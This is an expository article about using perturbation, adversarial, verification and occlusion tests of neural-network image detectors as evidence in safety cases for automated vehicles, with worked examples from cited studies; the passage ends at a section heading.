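# Sensitivity analyses of neural networks as evidence in safety cases for learned perception

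## Safety cases, learned perception and the three kinds of sensitivity analysis

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers in aviation, rail, defence and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and developers of automated vehicles now write them too. The hardest parts of a vehicle to argue for are those that interpret camera images. These are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on example data, and nobody can tell from the code why a network detects one pedestrian and misses another. Engineers therefore run sensitivity analyses, in which they change the input or the inside of the network in a controlled way and measure how the output, or the activity inside the network, changes. The value of such a measurement in a safety case depends on the claim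 that engineers use it to support.

### A small safety case

Suppose a manufacturer wants to argue for the pedestrian detector of a car that drives itself in town. A much reduced safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: on city streets, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, the pedestrian detector is acceptably safe.
  - Sub-claim: it finds pedestrians who are at least X pixels wide and Y pixels high in the image. Evidence: the share of such pedestrians found in a set of test images.
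  - Sub-claim: it still finds them when an object hides C% of the body. Evidence: the same share, for test images of partly hidden people.
  - Sub-claim: false alarms stay below FP% per frame. Evidence: a count of false alarms in the test images.

The example is invented, but its sub-claims adapt requirements from a case study in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019), which also uses letters for the limits instead of specific values.

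Many safety engineers draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims are called "goals" and appear in rectangles. Parallelograms hold "strategies", which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones; here the strategy would be "argue over each safety requirement on the detector". Circles hold pieces of evidence, called "solutions". Rounded boxes give the context, such as a definition of "city streets", and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it, and a small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished.

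The context and assumptions in the boxes beside the tree matter as much as the tree itself. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety argument holds only where these hold. If the manufacturer mounts the same camera lower on another car model, or lets the car drive at night, the old test results no longer support the top claim.

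An argument of this kind can fail in more than one place. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, notes that neither the evidence nor the argument is usually perfect. The test images may contain too few partly hidden people. Or the sub-claims may all be true and still not add up to the top claim: a detector could satisfy all three and draw every box a metre to the left of the person. (Burton and colleagues have two further requirements, on horizontal and vertical deviation, for just this reason or one close to it.)

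### What a perception network computes

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. One frame from an ordinary high-definition camera holds 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 numbers, though developers usually shrink or cut up the frame first. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with corner coordinates, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer discards every box that scores below a set threshold. The score looks like a probability, but Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, warn that common networks tend to be overconfident, and that many can produce arbitrarily high scores for images far from anything in their training data.

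Between image and boxes lie layers, each of which takes the numbers from earlier layers and computes new ones. Most image networks rely on convolutional layers. Such a layer contains a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights, often covering only 3 × 3 positions. The filter slides across the grid. At each position the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total by zero (other rules exist for this last step). For filter $k$ this gives

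$$F_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{k,c,i,j}\, I_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $I_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer's input, the $w$ are the weights and $b_k$ is a constant. The results form a new grid, $F_k$, which is the feature map of that filter. High values, or activations, mark the places where the input matched the filter's pattern. In early layers the patterns tend to be edges and patches of colour; further on, a feature map may respond to wheels or legs. No programmer chooses these patterns. Training adjusts the weights, step by step, so that the network's boxes come closer to the boxes that people have drawn on the training images. A "unit" is any internal part that an engineer can single out for study, either one neuron (a single computed value) or a whole feature map.

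Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones and counting a match where the two overlap enough. A pedestrian without a matching box is a missed detection, or false negative. A box without a pedestrian is a false detection, or false positive. In one street photograph from the study by Burton and colleagues, the detector correctly boxed a woman but also boxed a road sign. Gauerhof points out that a missed pedestrian can end in injury, while a "ghost object" can make the car brake sharply and cause a rear-end collision. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold reduces missed detections but increases false ones.

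### What code and accuracy leave open

With conventional software, an engineer can find the lines of code that implement a requirement, then review and test them. Gauerhof observes that a trained network lacks this link between requirements and lines of code. Its code multiplies and adds numbers, and what it has learned about pedestrians is stored in its weights. No individual weight corresponds to a requirement such as detecting people behind pushchairs.

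There is also no complete specification to trace from, because nobody can write down all the ways pedestrians can look. That is why developers turned to machine learning for this task. Paterson and colleagues write that a data set takes the place of the detailed specification. Gauerhof's detector learned from about 82,000 street images, which are the closest thing it has to a specification of what it should find. Willers and colleagues add that established methods such as fault tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the faults that could cause it, rely on causal relations that engineers can hardly ever establish between pixels and a network's predictions.

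Testing is the remaining source of evidence, and its results can look very good. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contains a small GSN argument for a learned cone detector. On the test data, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall (the share of real objects found) of 95.66%. The paper converts these counts into an opinion about the claim, with three parts that sum to one: belief 0.9558, disbelief 0.0434 and uncertainty 0.0008. Under the usual rule for such opinions, uncertainty equals 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of test cases, here 2,440. It therefore shrinks as the test set grows, whatever the test set contains, so the paper adds more uncertainty to allow for doubts such as those about the quality of the data.

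Recall also doesn't show which 106 cones the detector missed. It would be 95.66% whether the misses were scattered at random or nearly all involved cones lying on their side. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame would probably recover most random misses. But if nearly all the missed cones were overturned, the detector would have a systematic fault and would very likely miss the next overturned cone in every frame.

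Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, conclude that overall accuracy is not a sufficient criterion and that developers must also assess what causes the deviations. Burton and colleagues make the same criticism of test sets, which measure overall performance but may not reveal a specific systematic fault, such as a detector that depends too heavily on the lower half of the body. The test images are also likely to share the biases of the training images. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that images from a general-purpose collection are unlikely to support a claim about a specific application, since they probably do not represent its environment.

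An average can also make a system look less safe than it is. Willers and colleagues imagine a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would need a minute to cover that distance, yet common metrics count the miss the same as one directly in front of the car.

Adding test images of rare and dangerous scenes helps less than one might hope. A test result generalises to the road only if the test images follow the same distribution as the scenes on the road, and hand-picked rare scenes break that match. Such scenes are also hard to pick, because what counts as rare for a network depends on patterns of pixels. A scene that looks ordinary to a person may be hard for the network.

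In 2003, well before these detectors existed, Kurd and Kelly set out four safety criteria for neural networks in GSN in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, including that the network has learned the right function and that it tolerates faults in its inputs. They mentioned sensitivity analysis, and judged that a method that only compares inputs with outputs would not be enough to support the claim about the right function.

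### Perturbation, occlusion and ablation

A sensitivity analysis compares a measurement of a network's output before and after one deliberate change. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ an image and $m$ the measurement, such as a confidence score or the recall over a whole test set. Perturbation and occlusion tests alter the image and compare $m(f(x))$ with $m(f(x'))$, while unit ablation alters the network and compares $m(f(x))$ with $m(f'(x))$.

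A perturbation test alters the whole input. The engineer adds noise, blur or artificial haze, usually in steps of rising severity, and records how detection declines. Some tests instead search for the worst case, called an adversarial example, in which a pixel change too slight for a person to notice makes the network fail. These tests measure how far the image can deteriorate, or how little someone has to tamper with it, before the detector stops working. Haze is part of ordinary driving, whereas a worst-case pixel pattern may never arise by chance, so the two kinds of result bear on different claims.

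In an occlusion test, the engineer covers part of the image, typically with a plain patch, to find out which parts the detection depends on. If the score for a pedestrian falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the legs are covered but barely changes when the head is covered, the detector depends on the legs and may miss people standing behind parked cars. The engineer can also record activations inside the network instead of the final score. Burton and colleagues did this when they masked the lower half of detected pedestrians and checked which feature maps stopped activating.

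In unit ablation, the engineer switches off a neuron or feature map inside the network, for example by setting all its values to zero, then reruns the test images and measures how much performance drops. Repeating this for every unit ranks the units by how much the network depends on them. Activations alone cannot provide this ranking, because a feature map may respond strongly to legs while later layers make little use of it.

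Natural occlusion occurs when something in the scene, such as street furniture, a pushchair or a parked car, hides part of a person from the camera. In an occlusion test, an engineer covers part of the image on a computer, for example by placing a grey rectangle over somebody's legs. The sub-claim about C% of the body in the safety case above concerns natural occlusion, and its direct evidence is a set of photographs of people who really were partly hidden. The rectangle has straight edges and a uniform surface that hardly any street scene contains, so a network may fail because of the rectangle's odd appearance rather than because the legs are missing. A network may also succeed on rectangles but fail on pushchairs, whose wheels and frames create their own patterns. Occlusion tests can reveal what a detector depends on, but inferring its performance among real obstacles requires a further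 argument.

### The domain and three kinds of target

Every claim so far applies only under certain conditions, such as daylight, city streets and 50 km/h. The full set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including roads, weather, light and speeds, is its operational design domain. This domain determines which disturbances are worth testing. For example, perturbation tests should include heavy snow for a car meant for Oslo, but perhaps not for an airport shuttle in Dubai.

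Three further terms concern the question of how good is good enough, at three different levels.

An acceptance criterion sets how much residual risk is tolerable for the whole system. ISO's standard on the safety of intended functions (2022) defines it as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It may be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident per X kilometres. It may also rest on a comparison, as in ISO's example of a lane-keeping system whose unwanted tug at the steering is no worse than a gust of side wind that drivers are known to handle.

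Nobody can observe a risk directly, so engineers also need a validation target, a measurable value they must reach to argue that the system meets the acceptance criterion. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes it as an amount of testing, in hours or representative miles. Some authors treat "acceptance criterion" and "validation target" as synonyms, which blurs the difference between the level of risk society will tolerate and the amount of test driving meant to show that the system stays within it.

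A measurement target is the pass mark for one particular test of the learned component, for example that recall must not fall by more than five percentage points under moderate haze. The term comes from Burton and colleagues, who use it to spell out what an engineer asserts by offering a test result as evidence. In slightly simplified form:

$$E(S) > \text{MeasurementTarget} \;\Rightarrow\; P(G \mid A) > \text{ContractPerformance}$$

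Here $S$ is the sample of test inputs and $E(S)$ is the result measured on it. $A$ stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, and $G$ for the guarantees that the component must give, such as finding partly hidden pedestrians. ContractPerformance is the probability with which the component must keep those guarantees over all inputs that satisfy the assumptions, including untested ones. Running the test establishes the left side. The arrow is a postulate that needs its own supporting argument, which safety engineers call a confidence argument.

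## Perturbation tests: disturbing the whole image

In a perturbation test, the engineer chooses disturbances that can occur in the operational design domain, sets their strength, applies them to the test images, and compares the network's output before and after. For example, to test a requirement that recall fall by no more than five percentage points in moderate haze, the engineer must first define moderate haze and decide how to add it to an image.

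Engineers use "robustness" to describe a detector's ability to cope with plausible disturbances, its ability to withstand an adversarial search, and the results of formal verification, which tries to prove that no change within a given bound alters the output. A safety case therefore has to state which meaning it uses.

### From the operating domain to a list of disturbances

Weather is only one of many things that degrade a camera image. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of thirty causes that Li and colleagues published in 2022. The list has five groups: manufacturing differences between cameras, ageing, use (scratches, dirt, a knocked sensor), the environment, and interactions with the rest of the car, such as distortion by a curved windscreen. Shahbeigi and colleagues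 keep the causes that alter the brightness or position of pixels, and their table has 22 of them, each with two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, may be negligible, tolerable, or bad enough to impair detection.

They then apply situation coverage, which means listing the combinations of conditions a system can face and checking how many the engineers have dealt with. Within each group they combine all the states and remove contradictory combinations, which leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Each row becomes a condition on the performance requirement that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. The first row of the grid for use describes an undamaged, clean, correctly mounted camera, and the third adds a light scratch on the lens. An assessor can see at once which rows have no test.

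The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and its expert judgements are only illustrative. The grids also combine causes only within a group, so no grid covers a scratched lens at night. Multiplying the five grids together would cover this case but would produce more than 80 million rows.

An older compromise, from *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018), is to require only that every pair of states occur somewhere in the data. With three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and straight or curved roads, there are 21 such pairs. Each image covers three of them, and nine well-chosen images cover them all. The 22 camera problems above would yield a manageable 1,288 pairs. The data could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

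Someone also has to find out which conditions a set of recorded images already contains. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, sorts images with simple measurements: average brightness and the share of dark pixels for night, a sharpness score for motion blur, many bright pixels plus high contrast for glare, and bounding box height for small or distant pedestrians. These measurements only approximate the conditions, and a white van close to the camera might well be classified as glare.

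Engineers can also vary one condition at a time. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a requirements-engineering study, changed a pedestrian from an adult to a child and kept weather, walking speed, location and clothing fixed. The detector failed systematically on children, and the study also reports worse detection in fog. This design makes it easy to attribute a failure to its cause if the detector is reliable in the baseline runs, but here it was already unreliable for adults in those runs.

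### How much haze is moderate?

Once haze is on the list, the engineer needs a recipe for it. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this one:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\cdot 255\cdot M$$

$I$ is the original pixel value, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and $M$ is a smooth random pattern with values between 0 and 1 that makes the fog patchy. The opacity $\alpha$ sets the fog's strength, and the researchers draw it at random between 0.4 and 0.8 for each image.

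Suppose, for example, that a dark coat with a pixel value of 40 is in front of a pale wall with a value of 200, where the fog is at its whitest ($M = 1$). At an opacity of 0.4, the coat becomes 126 and the wall 222, so the difference between them shrinks from 160 to 96. At 0.8, the values are 212 and 244, a difference of 32. A person would still make out the coat, but the edges that the first layers of a network respond to are a fifth as strong as they were without fog.

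The same study blurs images horizontally over 15 to 34 pixels to imitate motion, and adds glare as a bright spot with a radius of 150 to 300 pixels. These ranges are easy to reproduce but hard to relate to road conditions. An operational design domain would more likely specify "visibility of at least 100 metres" than "an opacity of at most 0.6". The haze formula also has no term for distance, although real fog hides a pedestrian 80 metres away far more than one at 10 metres. A safety case that relies on synthetic haze therefore needs an argument linking the opacity setting to real weather.

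Another drawback of random strengths is that the result is an average over mild and severe cases. Raising the strength in steps shows where performance begins to decline. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) did this for three recent versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, and for another detector, RT-DETR, on a standard collection of everyday photographs. Accuracy fell steadily with severity for most disturbances. Disturbances from robustness research generally did more damage than distortions that imitate ordinary losses of picture quality. The researchers attributed this to the robustness disturbances being designed to disrupt the structures a network relies on.

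Much of this research goes back to ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They called the disturbances "common corruptions", and Michaelis and colleagues soon built a similar benchmark for object detection. Both are convenient for comparing networks, but their corruptions don't come from the operational design domain of a particular vehicle.

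### The perturbation loss metric

Cheng and colleagues proposed a way to condense a whole test into a single number. It needs a set of test images $D$, a list of disturbances $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and a bound $\varepsilon$ on their strength. If $s(x)$ is the network's score for the correct answer on image $x$, the metric is

$$M=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\min_{i}\Big[s\big(T_i(x,\varepsilon)\big)-s(x)\Big]$$

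For each image, the formula keeps only the disturbance that lowers the score most, then averages these worst cases over all images. In their example, the network gives a photograph of a car a score of 0.91. They disturb the photograph in three ways, and the most damaging lowers the score to 0.69, a change of −0.22.

Taking the worst case per image can show a larger loss than averaging each disturbance separately. Suppose one image loses 0.6 in haze and nothing from noise, while another loses nothing in haze and 0.6 from noise. The separate averages are 0.3 for both haze and noise, but the metric gives 0.6 because each image loses 0.6 under its worst disturbance.

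The value therefore depends on the list. Adding disturbances to the list can only make the result worse or leave it unchanged, since the minimum is then taken over more candidates. Two networks are comparable only if the engineers used the same disturbances at the same strengths, and a value without its list is useless as evidence. The list can also mix plausible disturbances with adversarial ones. In the car example, the most damaging change was an adversarial one found by a search method, so the loss of 0.22 does not measure how the network would cope with rain or dirt. For a safety case, it would be better to compute the metric separately for each kind of disturbance.

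A more serious problem is that averaging can hide a missed pedestrian. Suppose a network is tested on 100 images of pedestrians. Under the worst disturbance, 99 scores stay the same and one falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so the average loss is 0.9/100 = 0.009. A second network that loses 0.009 on every image has the same average loss, but its decline would make no practical difference, whereas the first network has almost certainly missed a pedestrian. Engineers can tell the two cases apart by also reporting the largest loss and the share of images whose score falls below the detection threshold.

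### Retinas and road tunnels

*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes two commercial projects that used this metric. The toolkit comes from fortiss, a research institute in Munich where Cheng and several of his co-authors worked.

The company Ubotica was developing a network that checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. Of the six disturbances its developers tried, Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels white or black, stood out.

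| Disturbance | Average loss of confidence, diseased eyes | Average loss of confidence, healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | about 50% | 10% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 5% | about 80% |

The developers suspected that Gaussian noise obscures the outlines of lesions, so the network finds fewer signs of disease, and that the network mistakes salt-and-pepper dots for small lesions. Both explanations fit the numbers, but Sahu and colleagues present them as speculation.

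The result is useful because it is split by class. The data set contained 9,316 diseased and 25,810 healthy cases. A pooled average with the same mix would show a loss of about 21% from Gaussian noise and about 60% from salt-and-pepper noise, making salt-and-pepper noise look like the main problem. But it is Gaussian noise that weakens the detection of disease, and a missed disease is usually worse than an unnecessary referral. The baseline also matters, because the network recognised only 63% of the diseased eyes even without added noise.

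In the other project, the Turkish company ISSD developed a system that monitors footage from surveillance cameras in road tunnels and raises an alarm when it detects a pedestrian or a stationary vehicle. ISSD began with a standard YOLOv3 detector, which lost 95% of its confidence on average under each of six synthetic disturbances (Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise, snow, haze and fog). It then retrained the detector with noisy images. One of the resulting models was more robust to weather and another to sensor noise. ISSD chose the second because snow and haze reach only the cameras near the entrances, while sensor noise can affect every camera.

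That is a sensible way to use the operational design domain to choose between two models. However, the improvement was tiny, and the retrained models still lost between 92% and 95%. Six very different disturbances all caused the same 95% loss, most likely because they were too strong for the test to distinguish between them.

### Lost confidence and missed detections

In an ordinary test on a 32-minute video, the same tunnel system missed none of the 97 stationary vehicles or 186 pedestrians. The old system, which used no neural network, missed 19 vehicles and 6 pedestrians.

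These results are consistent. The video presumably contained far less noise than the synthetic images. An event in a tunnel also lasts for many frames, so the system can miss a pedestrian in some of them without missing the event. Most importantly, a lower score causes a missed detection only if it falls below the detector's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the car whose score fell from 0.91 to 0.69 is still detected, but a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 is missed. The metric wrongly treats the car's case as worse because its score fell further.

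A high score doesn't guarantee a correct result either. The retinal developers also looked for test images that produced a pattern of internal activations absent from the training data, and found 27. The network got nine of them wrong, even though its average scores for the 27 images were 0.92 or more in every category of result.

A claim about missed pedestrians needs a count of missed pedestrians, under the same disturbances and at the threshold the vehicle will use. Confidence loss is still a useful early warning, because scores start to fall before detections disappear.

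### Real weather and simulated weather

Testing on photographs taken in bad weather avoids the question of whether synthetic haze is realistic. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 street images from clear days and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They measured accuracy as mAP50, which combines precision (the share of boxes that are right) and recall across confidence thresholds and averages the result over cars, buses, trucks and people. The table gives the percentage decline in mAP50 relative to clear daytime images.

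| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | People only, fog | People only, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 | 13.0 | 41.5 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 | 10.4 | 35.2 |
| YOLO11m | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 9.3 | 36.9 |
| DETR | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 | 11.4 | 49.1 |

Night was by far the worst condition. Fog made every detector between 9% and 13% worse at detecting people. Fog looks harmless overall because most of the detectors did better on buses and trucks in the fog images than in the clear ones, and the fog images contained only 23 buses. Mahin and colleagues also count any overall improvement as a decline of zero.

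Fog is unlikely to make buses easier to see, but the clear and bad-weather images come from two different collections, so the comparison also reflects differences in cameras, streets and labelling. A perturbation test on a computer changes only the disturbance, but that disturbance is artificial. A safety argument can use both, with real photographs to check whether the synthetic tests get the direction of the effect right.

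Relative declines can also mislead engineers choosing between detectors. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather accuracy on average, more than any other detector, while YOLO11m kept 75%. But YOLO11m was still more accurate in bad weather, at 0.51 against 0.45, because its clear-weather accuracy was higher.

The study also shows that a detector's confidence scores can be well calibrated even when it misses most of the people present. YOLO11m found 55% of people in clear daylight and 36% at night, missing more than 500 of the 829 people in the night images. Its calibration error, which measures how far the scores deviate from the share of detections that are correct, was low by day (0.021) and even lower at night (0.014). The calculation includes only the boxes that the detector produces, so it leaves out the pedestrians it misses. A safety case therefore can't cite good calibration as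 evidence that a detector finds people in the dark.

Simulation lets engineers change the weather without changing the street. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48.29 km/h). They ran five detectors on the same images and averaged the scores. A scenario counted as safe if the average reached 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance (25.55 metres) of the sign, and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards. The 0.75 threshold needs its own justification, but linking the test to stopping distance is clearly better than measuring only a loss of confidence, because it takes into account when the car needs the detection.

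The first round combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction of the sign, giving 972 scenarios. A second round added 1,056 harsher ones. Many scenarios were safe. Dense fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather and light settings.

Combined perturbations are harder to interpret because, without a comparison run, it is easy to blame the wrong one for a delay. With rain at night and a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, the average score reached 0.75 only about 12.5 metres from the sign, which is far too late. With the same ambulance in dry daylight, it reached 0.75 at about 13.5 metres. Most of the delay therefore came from the ambulance, and rain and darkness added roughly one metre.

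In a harsher scenario, with heavy rain, fog, dusk and a tree in front of the sign, the score rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres, fell again, and did not recover permanently until about 8 metres. A test that records only the first successful detection would miss the later drop.

There is also a weakness in how the study treats rain. It calculates stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{v\,r}{3.6} + \frac{v^2}{250\,f}$$

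where $v$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75, typical of dry asphalt, the result is about 26 metres. With 0.25, for wet asphalt, it is 50.72 metres. Vassilev and colleagues applied the dry figure to every scenario, including those with heavy rain. Detectors that recognise the sign 30 metres away in a downpour therefore pass, although by the study's own formula the car would slide past the sign. Rain makes the sign harder to see and the car harder to stop, and a pass mark should reflect both.

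### Searching for the worst change

Plausible disturbances are samples, and a detector may survive all of them and still fail on a slightly different image. An adversarial test looks for such an image deliberately. The simplest method, and the one behind the loss in Cheng's car example, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would increase or decrease the score. FGSM moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score:

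$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big)$$

A rough calculation shows why FGSM is so much more effective than random noise. If the network is almost linear near $x$ and all $n$ pixel values influence the score about equally, the small effects of an FGSM perturbation add up, so their total grows with $n$. With random noise of the same size, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of $n$. For a high-definition frame with 6,220,800 values, the effect of FGSM would be about 2,500 times larger. Real networks are neither linear nor equally sensitive everywhere, so the true ratio will differ, but the calculation explains how a network can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

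Adversarial results are weak evidence about weather and sensor faults, which do not follow the network's gradient as an attacker can. These tests therefore belong mainly to claims about security. An attack can also be visible. In one scenario by Vassilev and colleagues, the stop sign had altered colours, contrast and texture. In perfect weather the average score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and was about 0.40 at the stopping distance. At the lowest point the five detectors agreed closely, so agreement between networks is a poor sign that they are right.

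Stronger methods repeat the FGSM step many times from different starting points. Any failure they find is a counterexample that anyone can check, but a failure may still exist if they find none.

### Proving that no change matters

Formal verification addresses this gap. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, define local robustness through the smallest change $\delta$ that alters the network's answer for a given image $x$. A proof then has the form

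$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert<\delta:\quad f(x')=f(x)$$

Targeted robustness is a weaker property that rules out only one particular error. In Grese and Pasareanu's example, a network predicts how quickly a driver will react, and a proof might rule out the network labeling a fast reaction as slow. They use "sensitivity" only for the smallest change to a single input value, a much narrower meaning than the one used here.

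No computer can try every possible $x'$, so many tools calculate with ranges instead of numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, 2a-b)$, where $a$ may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The tool passes these ranges from layer to layer until it has a range for each output. If the pedestrian's score stays above the threshold throughout its range, the proof is complete. The ranges tend to become too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. For $a - a$, it obtains a range from −0.2 to 0.2 instead of zero. The proof may therefore fail even if the pedestrian's score would stay above the threshold for every possible $x'$.

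For a detector, the position of the box matters as well. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) studied a network that locates the runway for an approaching aircraft. They score a predicted box by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the area the two cover together. If a box of area 6 and a correct box of area 9 share an area of 1, the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14. Their method first computes a range for each of the four box coordinates under all permitted disturbances, and then the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have. If that lowest IoU is at least 0.5, the detection is provably stable for this image under the permitted disturbances.

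The small scale of the experiment shows that such proofs are still far from covering a network that processes car camera images. Cohen and colleagues used 40 synthetic images of a single airport in clear weather, reduced to 256 × 256 pixels, and a small network with three convolutional layers. The white noise went up to 0.002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, that is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

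Verification tools are improving, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an object detector included in that year's edition, a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core and images of 52 × 52 pixels. A high-definition frame has 767 times as many pixels. The property to prove was that at least one box still finds the object, so a proof would not rule out ghost objects.

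*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider range of benchmarks. One was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where some tasks change a single pixel and others change all 150,528 input values. Another used vision transformers, a newer type of image network, cut down to two or three layers. The permitted change for these networks was 1/255, a single brightness step, and they classified only about 60% of undisturbed images correctly. A proof of robustness guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, so for a misclassified image it would guarantee that the answer stays wrong.

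Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round, and rounding can change the result near a decision boundary. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore needs evidence that the network in the vehicle computes the same results as the verified model.

The biggest difficulty is the bound itself. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that limits on individual pixel changes don't capture the structure of many real effects. In the fog example, even light fog raised the dark coat's pixel value from 40 to 126, a change of 86 steps, through one setting that affected the whole image in a coordinated way. A bound that allowed every pixel to change independently by up to 86 steps would include that foggy image, but also images in which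 the coat has vanished, and no detector could be robust to those. Estornell and colleagues instead model geometric changes in what the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues take a similar approach to brightness and contrast, using a single number to control the whole disturbance. Such proofs come closer to the conditions in an operational design domain, but somebody has to write a mathematical model of each condition first.

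Even a perfect robustness proof covers only one image and others very close to it. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) accept such proofs as support for low-level claims but consider them insufficient on their own for claims about the safety of a whole system. System-level claims depend on the probability of failure in operation, which weights every input by how often it occurs, and robustness proofs don't include these weights. The researchers suggest using proofs and other evidence from development to justify some initial confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. The remaining confidence must then come from operational data.

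## Occlusion tests: covering part of the image

An occlusion test can show which part of the image a detection depends on if the engineer covers one small area after another. For example, it can reveal that the detection of a pedestrian depends on the kerb, which not every pedestrian will have nearby. Noise, haze and worst-case pixel changes don't show this because they affect the whole image.

### Sliding the patch

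Zeiler and Fergus made occlusion tests popular in 2014. The engineer places a plain grey square in the top left corner of the image, runs the network and notes the score of the correct class. The engineer then moves the square a few pixels and repeats the run until the square has covered every part of the image. The scores, laid out by position, form an occlusion heatmap. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used a square 29 pixels wide and moved it 3 pixels at a time across images of 224 × 224 pixels. That makes 66 positions in each direction, or 4,356 runs of the network for a single image.

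A detector outputs many boxes, so the engineer must also choose which score to record. Cheng and colleagues take the highest score for the correct class among all boxes that overlap significantly with the hand-drawn box. They call a position "hot" if the score there is below a threshold $\rho$, so hot positions are those where covering the image harms detection.

Let $H$ be the set of hot positions and $O$ the set of positions at which the patch covers at least part of the object. The two metrics are

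$$\text{interpretation precision}=\frac{|H\cap O|}{|H|}\qquad\qquad \text{occlusion sensitivity coverage}=\frac{|H\cap O|}{|O|}$$

Both require a pixel-by-pixel outline of the object, since a box around a pedestrian also contains background.

In their example, a heatmap for a pedestrian has nine hot positions. The patch touches the body at 30 positions, and five of those are hot, all at the head. Interpretation precision is therefore 5/9, or 56%, and occlusion sensitivity coverage is 5/30, or 17%.

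Four of the nine hot positions lie beside the person, which weakens the claim that the detector recognises pedestrians by their bodies. The detection depends partly on the surroundings and might fail in front of a different background. Cheng and colleagues tested a street photograph of a person in front of a red car and found that the network identified the car mostly by the right areas, while many of the person's hot positions were off the body. They recommend testing such a class in other contexts and adding training images with different surroundings.

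For the claim about partly hidden pedestrians, a low value is good. The 5/30 means that a patch of this size can hide most parts of the body without pushing the score below $\rho$, but not that the detector tolerates 83% of all real obstacles. If the head is hot in many images, the engineer should also test people whose heads are out of view, just as Cheng and colleagues would test a dog whose head is behind a signpost.

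### How the threshold and the patch size change both values

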